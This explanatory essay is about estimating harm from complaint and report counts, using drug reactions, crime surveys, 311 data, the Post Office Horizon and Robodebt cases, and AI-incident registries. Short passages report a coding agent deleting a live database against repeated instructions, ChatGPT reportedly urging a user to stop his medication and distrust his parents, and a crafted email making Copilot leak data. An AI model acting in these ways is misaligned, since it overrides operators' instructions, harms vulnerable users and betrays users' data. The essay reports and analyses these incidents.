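*Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) reports a telephone survey of 5,147 American households conducted in January 1980. The researchers asked about 33 problems from the previous three years, such as faulty goods, unpaid debts and discrimination, and mostly excluded those worth less than $1,000. About 42% of households had at least one grievance. The researchers then asked these households whether they had sought a remedy from the other side, whether the other side had resisted, and whether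 lawyers or courts had become involved.

| Out of every 1,000 grievances | All types | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person asked the other side for a remedy | 718 | 294 | 879 |
| Other side resisted | 449 | 216 | 765 |
| Person used a lawyer | 103 | 29 | 588 |
| Case reached a court | 50 | 8 | 451 |

Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans were quite willing to assert themselves when the stakes were high, with the major exception of discrimination. Fewer than a third of people with discrimination grievances asked for a remedy, though another 27% complained without asking for anything. Miller and Sarat suggest several reasons, including that complainers get a reputation as troublemakers even if they win, and that someone who needs a job may do better to keep looking than to fight an employer who didn't want to hire her.

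What an absence of complaints shows depends on who would receive them. Of every 1,000 discrimination grievances, an employer would hear of 294 from people seeking a remedy, and a judge would hear of eight. If a district had 200 such grievances, each with an eight-in-1,000 chance of reaching court, there would be a 20% chance that the judge saw none. A judge who relied on caseload would also think that divorced couples were the main source of trouble in the district.

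The figures leave out everyone who stopped at the first step, because the survey began with problems that people recognised and could recall. Many injuries that nobody perceived "simply have no hope of being recorded" in such research, according to *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*. People are also more likely to forget a problem they let drop than one they fought over. So 72% is the share of recognised, remembered and fairly expensive grievances that led to a claim. The share of all injuries that did so must be lower, but the survey can't show by how much.

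In medicine, researchers can find unreported harm by looking for it themselves. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was lower, but still 85%, in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (2026) still describes under-reporting across many settings, including of reactions that staff recognised at the bedside.

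Failure to notice harm can't explain all of this underreporting. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and often fatal drug reaction in which large areas of skin come away, is hard to overlook. But only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years reached the national reporting programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian hospital that reported 72% of its severe skin reactions. A regulator who assumed that rate applied in Canada would underestimate the number of Canadian cases by a factor of 18.

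In Miller and Sarat's study, 72% of grievances led to a claim, whereas only about 6% of drug reactions led to a report. Part of the gap arises because the drug studies include reactions that only the researchers had recognised. Incentives probably explain much of the rest, since a person who makes a claim wants her money back, while a doctor who reports a side effect spends time on a form that mainly benefits other doctors' patients. Most complaints about institutions and AI systems lie somewhere between these two cases, and an institution that offers no remedy should expect a reporting rate closer to the doctors'.

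Drug reports are useful even when only 6% of reactions are reported, because most drugs are taken by many people. If a reaction affects 200 patients, the chance that nobody reports it is less than one in 100,000. If it affects 20, the chance is 29%. A lack of reports to a large scheme is therefore good evidence that a drug doesn't cause a common reaction, but poor evidence that it doesn't cause a rare one.

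### Leaving instead of complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that people who don't complain may leave instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he described two ways people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can stop buying from it or resign, which he called exit, or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty to the organisation makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain.

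Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries were taking their business. Economists would expect competition to force an improvement. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the most, had been the first to switch to lorries. Because the state covered its losses, the railway could survive without their money and no longer had to deal with their complaints.

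Complaints can fall because the people who complain most have left. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 subscribers. Each month, one in five of the 500 most demanding subscribers complains, as does one in 200 of the other 9,500, so the company receives about 148 complaints. If the chatbot gets worse and 400 of the demanding subscribers cancel, the number falls to about 68, assuming the remaining subscribers complain at the same rates as before. The company has lost 4% of its subscribers, but complaints have fallen by more than half, so a manager who tracks only complaints would think the product had improved.

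Unhappy users can often leave instead of complaining, so an auditor should read their silence alongside the number of cancellations. Subjects usually don't have that option, since a claimant who gives up on the benefits office loses the money and a prisoner can't leave. If complaining is also dangerous or useless, subjects may do nothing, and their silence then looks much like contentment.

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov used archives to study citizens' complaints in communist Bulgaria and East Germany. These governments had no free elections or free press, so they encouraged citizens to write in about housing, shortages and bad officials, and Bulgarian party officials used the letters to gauge public opinion. Dimitrov argues that writing such a letter was a sign of trust, because people wrote when they thought the authorities might fix the problem. Complaints fell in the last years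 of these regimes because people had stopped expecting an answer, so the decline gave officials reason to worry.

Better government is an unlikely explanation for the fall in letters, because Bulgaria's economy was in serious trouble in the 1980s. The link to trust is less certain, because nobody measured trust directly, and warning signs are easy to find in the archives of a state known to have collapsed. The argument would be stronger if complaints had stayed high in otherwise similar states that survived. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman revisited the case of East Germany and concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in 1989. He thought the flight of thousands to the West had encouraged others to protest in the streets, so people who stop writing to the authorities may be complaining in other ways.

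Dimitrov's argument seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which silence could only lower the chance of a fault. But Dimitrov's argument takes into account that people also complain to sound institutions. Suppose that families at a well-run care home feel free to complain about the food and the laundry, and do so three times in an average month. If the complaints arrive independently, the chance of a month with none is about 5%. At a second home, staff take complaints out on the residents, so families make only one every five months on average, and the chance of a month with none is 82%. A month without complaints is therefore about 16 times as likely at the second home, and an inspector who sees one should be more suspicious than before.

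Treating silence as a warning sign can go badly wrong. In February 1942, a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out to Earl Warren, a senior official in California, that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were waiting for the right moment. The government later interned them. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences) explains the mistake. Saboteurs might wait before acting, but people who aren't saboteurs commit no sabotage, so its absence has to count in their favour. The care home is different because a good home does produce complaints. Anyone who treats silence as a warning sign should be able to say how many complaints they would expect if the institution were working well.

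### The dispute over emergency calls in Milwaukee

If lost trust silences people, calls for help should fall after a scandal. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, outside a party. Most of the city learned of it in February 2005, when a newspaper published the story. The sociologists Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk estimated in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016) that residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls in the year after the story than they otherwise would have, and that Black neighbourhoods accounted for more than half of the drop. Homicides rose that spring and summer, so a fall in crime did not seem to explain the drop in calls.

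Nobody can observe a call that a resident didn't make, so the researchers estimated the number of missing calls. They fitted a trend to the calls before and after the story, allowing for the season and other influences, and compared the result with what the model predicted would have happened without the story. The estimate depends on how well the model describes the weeks in between.

In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on a single extreme week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story appeared. When he left that week out, the same analysis showed no statistically significant effect on calls. He also tried methods that rely mainly on the weeks just before and after the story, and found no drop in the city as a whole or in its Black neighbourhoods. A plot of the data showed that weekly calls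 were steady around the date the story appeared.

One week can matter this much because it falls at the end of the series, where there are other values on only one side to hold the fitted line in place. An odd value there can tilt the whole line more easily than one in the middle, and this changes the line's value for the week of the story, almost a year earlier.

In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), Desmond and his colleagues offered further analyses and stood by their conclusion. But Zoorob's objection is serious. If a newspaper story had suddenly put thousands of people off calling the police, the drop should be visible in the following weeks' calls without much modeling. His short comparisons could have missed a slower loss of trust, but that would also be harder to attribute to one story. The Milwaukee calls are at best weak evidence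 that the scandal deterred people from calling the police.

Calls to the police are not good evidence that people still trust them, either. A woman who hears someone breaking in downstairs may call the police even if she distrusts them, because there is nobody else to call. Someone who sees a stranger being robbed has more choice about whether to call. To separate a change in crime from a change in willingness to call, researchers would need a count of crimes that doesn't depend on calls, such as gunshots picked up by microphones or stabbings treated in hospitals.

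### What to find out before taking silence as good news

A benefits manager who sees no complaints about late payments should check what else is in the complaint log. If claimants send forty letters a month about the telephone queue, they evidently know where to write and dare to do so, and the absence of letters about late payments is some evidence that payments are on time. If the log is empty, the manager should send in a few test complaints and see whether they arrive.

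She then needs to estimate *r*, which she may be able to do from an old failure. Suppose the office knows that a computer fault delayed 100 payments last spring. If two of those claimants complained, the reporting rate for late payments is roughly 2%. At that rate, the chance that 200 late payments this spring would produce no complaints is less than 2%, so the lack of complaints is reassuring. If none of the 100 complained, the rate might be as high as 3% or close to zero, and the manager can conclude very little.

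The estimate applies only to similar harms and similar people. Claimants who will write about a late payment may say nothing about an official who insulted them, because they will have to face him again. Last spring's rate is out of date if the office has since changed its complaint form, or if newspapers have since reported that it punished a complainer. The manager should also check how many claimants have withdrawn their applications and ask some of them why.

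Waiting longer for complaints doesn't help detect harms that people can't notice. If job applicants don't know that a program ranked them, the chance that any of them will report its mistakes is close to zero, so silence from 10,000 of them is no better evidence that the program works than silence from ten. To find mistakes, the employer would have to tell applicants about the program or compare how it ranks applicants with similar qualifications.

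## Can counts of reports be turned into rates?

Once complaints do arrive, a manager usually wants to know how common the problem is. She needs a rate, but the complaint log gives her only a count, which depends on three things:

expected reports = N × h × r

Here *N* is the number of people exposed to the system, *h* is the rate of harm, and *r* is again the reporting rate. For simplicity, the formula assumes that nobody reports a harm that didn't happen.

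Suppose two districts each receive 20 complaints about late benefit payments in a year:

| District | Claimants | Late payments | Reporting rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 2% | 20 |
| South | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 20% | 20 |

Late payment is ten times as common in North, but the two logs look the same. Collecting complaints for another ten years wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of *h* times *r* more precise, and many pairs of values have the same product. Separating *h* from *r* requires either more information or an assumption about who reports.

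### Counting repeat reports

Sometimes the log already contains the extra information needed to turn counts into rates. If five people independently report the same fallen tree, people in that neighbourhood evidently report fallen trees readily. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) turned this idea into a method in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* and tried it on New York's 311 service, which residents use to report problems such as damaged trees to the city. They adapted the method from wildlife research, where repeat sightings of known species help to estimate how many species nobody has seen.

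The method uses the first report only to establish that a problem exists. It then counts further reports until an inspector or work crew deals with the problem, or until a time limit runs out. The reporting speed is:

λ = repeat reports ÷ days of observation

The first report of a problem can't be used to estimate λ, because a problem enters the data only if somebody reports it. If people make the first report as quickly as later ones, it comes an average of 1/λ days after the problem begins.

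For example, suppose a city knows of 20 dangerous branches in each of two neighbourhoods and observes each branch for ten days after the first report, which gives 200 days of observation per neighbourhood. Residents of one neighbourhood send 20 repeat reports, so λ is 0.1 a day and the average wait for a report is ten days. Residents of the other send five, so the average wait is 40 days. If an unreported branch falls harmlessly after 20 days, the chance that somebody reports it in time is 1 − e^(−20λ), which is 86% in the first neighbourhood and 39% in the second. Dividing the 20 known branches by these chances gives an estimated true total of about 23 in the first neighbourhood and 51 in the second.

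Liu and colleagues started with 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from the three years to June 2020. They removed repeats by the same caller, which say nothing about how readily other people report. They also dropped requests that nobody had inspected, because the parks department identifies duplicates only among inspected ones. This left 81,638 incidents. The model estimated these average waits before a first report:

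| Problem with an average-sized tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

In a finer comparison, residents reported similar problems about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and larger shares of graduates and white residents, and population density didn't explain these patterns. Liu and colleagues also analysed about 950,000 street and water requests in Chicago. They again found large gaps between neighbourhoods, though some of the demographic patterns differed from New York's.

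Areas with more known incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly slower reporting, so a parks department official who took a high count as a sign that people there were quick to report would have been wrong.

The researchers tested the method using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Since the storm had presumably caused most of the new damage, the researchers knew roughly when it had happened and could compare actual delays with the model's predictions. The method was much better at comparing kinds of incident than at dating individual ones. With incidents sorted into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but for individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20.

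The model also treats about two-thirds of incidents as ones that could never attract a second report, such as a resident's request to have a tree pruned. But an incident could also lack a second report because people report slowly, and the data can't fully distinguish the two explanations. The researchers got similar results when they left this part of the model out.

The method requires above all that several people can encounter the same incident and report it independently. A late benefit payment or a harmful private conversation with a chatbot happens to one person, so nobody else can report it. The method suits a software bug that many people encounter, unless they don't report it because they can see that somebody already has.

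### When one group makes up too much of the log

For private harms, an investigator can compare the people who report with the people who use the system. Suppose disabled people are 20% of a benefits office's claimants but send 40% of its complaints. They may be harmed twice as often as the average claimant, or they may complain twice as readily. In general:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative readiness to report

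*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to search for groups that a system harms disproportionately. The investigator has to set a limit on how much groups differ in how readily they report, but doesn't have to know each group's reporting rate. If disabled claimants send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average claimant, their relative harm is at least 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6. If they might send twice as many, the minimum is 1, and the reports are no evidence that the office treats them worse.

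This test requires knowing each group's share of all users, whereas the proportional reporting ratio for drugs compares reports only with other reports. An employer may know the age and sex of every job applicant, but an outside body that collects complaints about a chatbot may not know who uses it.

Reports arrive one at a time, and a collector wants to act before all of them are in. But if it runs an ordinary statistical test after every new report, chance alone will eventually set off a false alarm. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from a particular group. After each report:

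new money = old money × (1 + k(x − m))

Here *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise. *m* is the largest share of reports that the collector is willing to attribute to differences in reporting. *k* is the size of the bet, which the program adjusts as it learns.

If *m* is 20% and *k* is 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. When the group really sends 20% of reports, the gains and losses cancel out on average. When it sends 50%, he typically turns £1 into £290 after about 50 reports.

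A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of multiplying his money by 290, however long he plays. So a collector that starts with £1 for each of 29 groups, and raises an alarm when any group's money reaches £290, has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An alarm counts as false only if the group's share of reports was within the limit. If the limit was wrong, a group that merely complains more can still set off an alarm that isn't false in this sense.

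Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis after vaccination in the order they arrived, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Government advisers noticed the pattern among young people in mid-May, so the test might have given several weeks' warning about young men.

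That comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Also, even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, and the researchers didn't subtract these ordinary cases.

The second trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated complaints, since no such reporting system existed. The data covered about 183,000 applicants to three of America's largest lenders, in 115 groups by race, sex and age. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They tried three patterns of complaint. In the first, 90% of these financially healthy applicants complained when refused, compared with 10% of the most indebted. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. In the third, the most indebted complained most.

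With the limit set at 1.2 times a group's share of applicants, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 complaints under the three complaint patterns respectively. The groups it flagged had suffered the harm about 1.7 times as often as average. The alarm came soonest when the people with the weakest grievances complained most, so a quick alarm doesn't show that the reports are good. A faster but less rigorous version of the test did worse. With one choice of limit, the groups it flagged under that last pattern had been harmed only 1.05 times as often as average.

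These results are encouraging, but the guarantee behind them did not hold in the simulations. A limit of 1.2 guarantees a real disparity of that size only if every group reports equally readily, and some simulated groups sent up to 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. To be sure of a disparity of 1.2, the researchers would have needed a limit of 3.24, far above any they tried. They could calculate this only because the complaints were simulated. Readiness to report varied threefold between parts of New York, so a collector that assumes differences of 25% should have evidence for that assumption.

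### Asking people whether they reported

A collector can measure the reporting rate by surveying people whether or not they have reported anything. In the United States, the National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates 23.3 violent crimes for every 1,000 people aged 12 or over, of which the police learned of 11.2, or 48%. For property crimes, the share was 30%.

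The share of crimes reported to police varies greatly by type. Police learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts but only 25% of other thefts from households, perhaps because insurers want a police report before they pay for a stolen vehicle. At those rates, 100 reported motor vehicle thefts correspond to about 133 actual ones, while 100 other reported thefts correspond to about 400. Ranking these crimes by police records would therefore greatly understate how common other thefts are relative to motor vehicle thefts.

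A survey avoids having to assume who reports crimes to the police, but it requires assumptions about who answers the survey and how honestly. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that only about 49% of the people selected in 2024 answered, and that the published margins of error don't account for any differences between people who answered and people who didn't. If crime victims are harder to reach than other people, the survey will miss some of them.

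Small samples also make the percentages vary more from year to year. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated share of robberies known to the police rose from 42% to 73%, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Victims' behaviour probably didn't change that much in a year. The 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample, because the other half was used to test a new questionnaire.

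*Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a 2024 violent crime rate of 28.7 per 1,000 people with the new questionnaire and 23.3 with the old one. For rape and sexual assault, the rates were 3.2 and 2.0. The crime analyst Jeff Asher observes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report to the police. Victims apparently withhold some crimes from interviewers too. If the police knew about none of the extra violent crimes, they would know about 39% of all violent crimes, not 48%.

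Police counts and surveys can also show different trends. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates from police records that violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025. Aggravated assault fell in both sources, by 7.2% in police records, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year*, and by 31% in the survey. If both figures were exact, victims or witnesses would have to have become about a third more likely to tell the police. But given the survey's published standard errors, the fall could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, so chance could explain the whole gap.

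A benefits office could run a small version of this survey by asking 1,000 randomly chosen claimants whether their last payment was late and whether they had complained. If 100 had been paid late and five of them had complained, the reporting rate would be about 5%. With only five complainers, the true rate could easily be 2% or 11%, so the office would do better to use the survey's direct estimate of late payments than to scale up the number of complaints in its log.

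### Looking in the company's own logs

The company that runs an AI system may be able to search its records for harm without waiting for complaints. OpenAI did this in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people.

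The same month, *WIRED* magazine described 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission had received between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. Seven alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusions, paranoia or a similar crisis.

Dividing the seven complaints by OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users doesn't give a reporting rate for this harm. The complaints were made to an American agency over several months, while the estimate covers the whole world for one week. The people who complained also blamed ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness, including any who would have been just as ill without a chatbot. The reporting rate is probably very low, since few people would think of taking a mental health crisis to a trade regulator.

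OpenAI's estimate has the advantage of a known number of users, but such conversations are so rare that small detection errors can change the result substantially, as OpenAI itself warned. If its method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The method could also miss people whose delusions sound like ordinary conversation. A weekly figure doesn't show the yearly total either, because the same people might show signs every week or different people might each time. Outsiders can't check any of this without access to the conversations.

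The complaints can't show how common such crises are, but they describe what people think went wrong. A mother in Utah told the commission that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. An investigator could check that claim against the transcript. A percentage of users with signs of psychosis doesn't show what the chatbot said to them, which is the part OpenAI can change.

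Counts of public posts also can't be turned into rates without data on usage. In their 2026 proposal for collecting reports about AI, Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and a researcher watching the forum could have noticed the increase almost immediately. But the analysis couldn't show how many people used ChatGPT this way, because nobody outside OpenAI had data on usage. Dai and colleagues add that problems that make funny or shocking posts are more likely to spread on social media, and that a serious fault affecting a small group may never spread.

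### How a case came to light

Registries of AI failures have a further problem, because they combine cases that people published for very different reasons. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosures involving AI agents, systems that can act by using tools such as email or a database. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

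The main set contains 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24%. That may sound like an estimate of how often agent failures hurt someone, but it mostly reflects how the cases came to light. Across the full registry, the split is stark:

| How the case came to light | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild, and failures without an attacker | 202 | 179 (89%) |
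| Researchers' demonstrations, and flaws disclosed to vendors | 285 | 5 (2%) |

If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations and flaws, with the same results, the share of records in the full registry with real harm would have fallen from 38% to 24%, even though agents would have been no safer. The share also depends on which sources are included. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share in the main set rose from 24% to 40%.

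We also can't tell from the registry whether greater autonomy makes agents more dangerous. In the main set, real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving systems that need a person's approval to act, and in 54% of cases involving fully autonomous ones. Autonomous agents may well be more dangerous, since nobody is there to stop a mistake. But researchers may also have tested more of the systems that ask for approval. Only two cases in that group came from sources other than research and disclosure, compared with 33 in the autonomous group. To separate these explanations, someone would need to know how many agents of each kind were in use and search equally hard for failures in both.

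Repeat reports don't help here as they did with New York's trees. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate entries but warn that duplicates can't show how many events went unreported, because the duplicates' sources overlap. For example, ten articles about the deleted database may all come from one person's post.

### When counts can be compared

A count of confirmed cases always gives a minimum for the true total. If an auditor verifies 20 late payments in North, the office made at least 20, whatever the reporting rate.

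Comparing two counts of reports is safest when users were assigned to the systems at random. Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users, and that half sends 300 complaints about wrong answers while the other half sends 100. Both halves contain about the same mix of people and use the same complaint form, so the new version probably gives more wrong answers. The comparison would be unreliable if the new version also changed how likely users were to notice or report a wrong answer, for example by sounding so confident that they missed its mistakes or by displaying the complaint button more prominently.

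Even without random assignment, a large difference in complaints can show a difference in harm. If North receives ten times as many complaints per claimant as South, and evidence suggests their reporting rates differ by no more than a factor of three, then harm is at least three times as common in North. If North receives only twice as many, differences in reporting could explain the entire gap.

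Comparisons of report counts are least reliable between different kinds of harm, between products with different users, and between periods before and after a news story. A table that ranks AI companies by number of complaints usually has several of these problems, and also tends to put the company with the most users at the top.

Institutions often make a change in the number of reports hard to interpret by changing the system and the way people report problems at the same time. If a benefits office introduces new payment software and an easier complaint form in the same month, and complaints double, nobody can tell whether payments got worse. The office could instead give the easier form to a random half of claimants for the first few months. Both halves would use the same software, so the difference between their complaints would measure the effect of the form. The office could then compare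 complaints from the half with the old form with those from the previous year to judge whether payments got worse.

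## What happens to reports that contradict the institution?

A benefits office can estimate how many payments are late and still decide that the claimants who complained were mistaken. Some people think reports are unreliable mainly because the people who make them forget, misunderstand what happened to them and sometimes lie. Others think the main problem is that the institution receiving a complaint often stands to lose if it is true. In two well-documented cases, from Britain and Australia, institutions rejected reports that were right. In a third, from Ireland, a commission set up to listen to people kept most of what they said separate from its findings.

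### Subpostmasters and Horizon

Subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract. In 1999 the Post Office began giving them Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. The contract made subpostmasters liable only for losses caused by their staff or by their own carelessness or error.

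Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. As she followed the adviser's instructions, the shortfall on her screen doubled. She says the Post Office told her that nobody else was having such problems, and many other subpostmasters remember hearing the same. She had to declare that her accounts balanced to keep the branch open, so when she could no longer make up the losses, she signed figures she knew were wrong. A Post Office investigator reported that he had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007.

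The Post Office could prosecute people without the police. It wrongly prosecuted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2013, according to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*. In May 2009 a trade magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and by September they had formed an action group with others. The Post Office later hired independent investigators, Second Sight, but dismissed them in 2015 and closed its mediation scheme.

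Alan Bates and 554 others then sued. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

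The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed 611 more, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Claimants had received about £1.73 billion in redress by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

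The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by Sir Wyn Williams, held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses. Williams concluded in his first volume, published in July 2025, that some senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Railton, in *We apologise unreservedly*). In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes, which will cover the history in order from Horizon's beginnings to this year.

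### The presumption that a computer works

A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon in court also faced a presumption that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Courts in England and Wales have applied this presumption since 2000. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and the Post Office had written to the commission in 1995 to support the change, as Computer Weekly revealed.

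The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), explains that to rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, a defendant need only show that the software may have been faulty. The other side must then prove that it worked. But Fujitsu held the error logs, and a subpostmaster who didn't know that a particular bug existed could hardly ask for the file on it. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes.

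The presumption can mislead courts even when computers are usually right, because courts see only disputed cases. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the system wrongly reports a shortfall in one account in 1,000. It is right 99.9% of the time but creates 120 false shortfalls a year. If 40 subpostmasters steal in the same year, the computer will have caused 75% of the 160 unexplained shortfalls. These numbers are invented, but whenever faults are rare and theft is rarer, a reliable computer can cause most of the shortfalls that reach court.

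The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in the House of Lords, then withdrew her amendment while urging the government to act (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a minister, spoke of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion". When the Lords returned to the bill on 10 March, a speaker who had met the minister raised the use of court procedure rules and complained that the presumption remained in place (Parallel Parliament).

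The ministry reasonably worries that the old section's wording, if restored, would cover every text message and email chain. Its own suggested boundary would avoid this by covering results that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and leaving out messages and photographs that a device merely records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* goes further and argues that the Law Commission's reasoning was wrong from the start.

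### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and claimants report what they earned in each one. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid someone over a whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began testing a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, that compared the two. If they disagreed and the claimant didn't explain the gap, a computer spread the tax office's figure evenly:

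assumed fortnightly income = income for the year ÷ 26

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she claimed. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, she appears entitled to only $200. The department would demand back $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in all, although she owes nothing.

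Her own reports were better evidence than the tax data, because benefits were legally calculated for each fortnight and only she had supplied fortnightly figures. The department still made her disprove the average. Claimants had to find payslips from jobs they had left five or more years earlier, although the department had told people to keep them for only six months. Before Robodebt, its staff had often used their legal powers to get such records from employers. Under Robodebt, if a claimant didn't answer, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the department used the average.

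Some claimants appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging other claimants' income. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where a ruling would have been public. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the judge had nothing left to decide. It conceded a second case, Deanna Amato's, that November.

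In 2021 Bernard Murphy, the judge in a class action, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on income averaging, and that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when his office investigated complaints in 2017.

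### The Mother and Baby Homes Commission

For much of the twentieth century, unmarried Irish women who became pregnant often gave birth in mother and baby homes, many of them run by nuns, and many of the children were placed for adoption. In 2015, after a local historian, Catherine Corless, traced the deaths of 796 children at the home in Tuam, the government set up a Commission of Investigation. Its Investigation Committee took evidence on oath, while its Confidential Committee heard from about 550 people without an oath or cross-examination and wrote a separate report of what they said.

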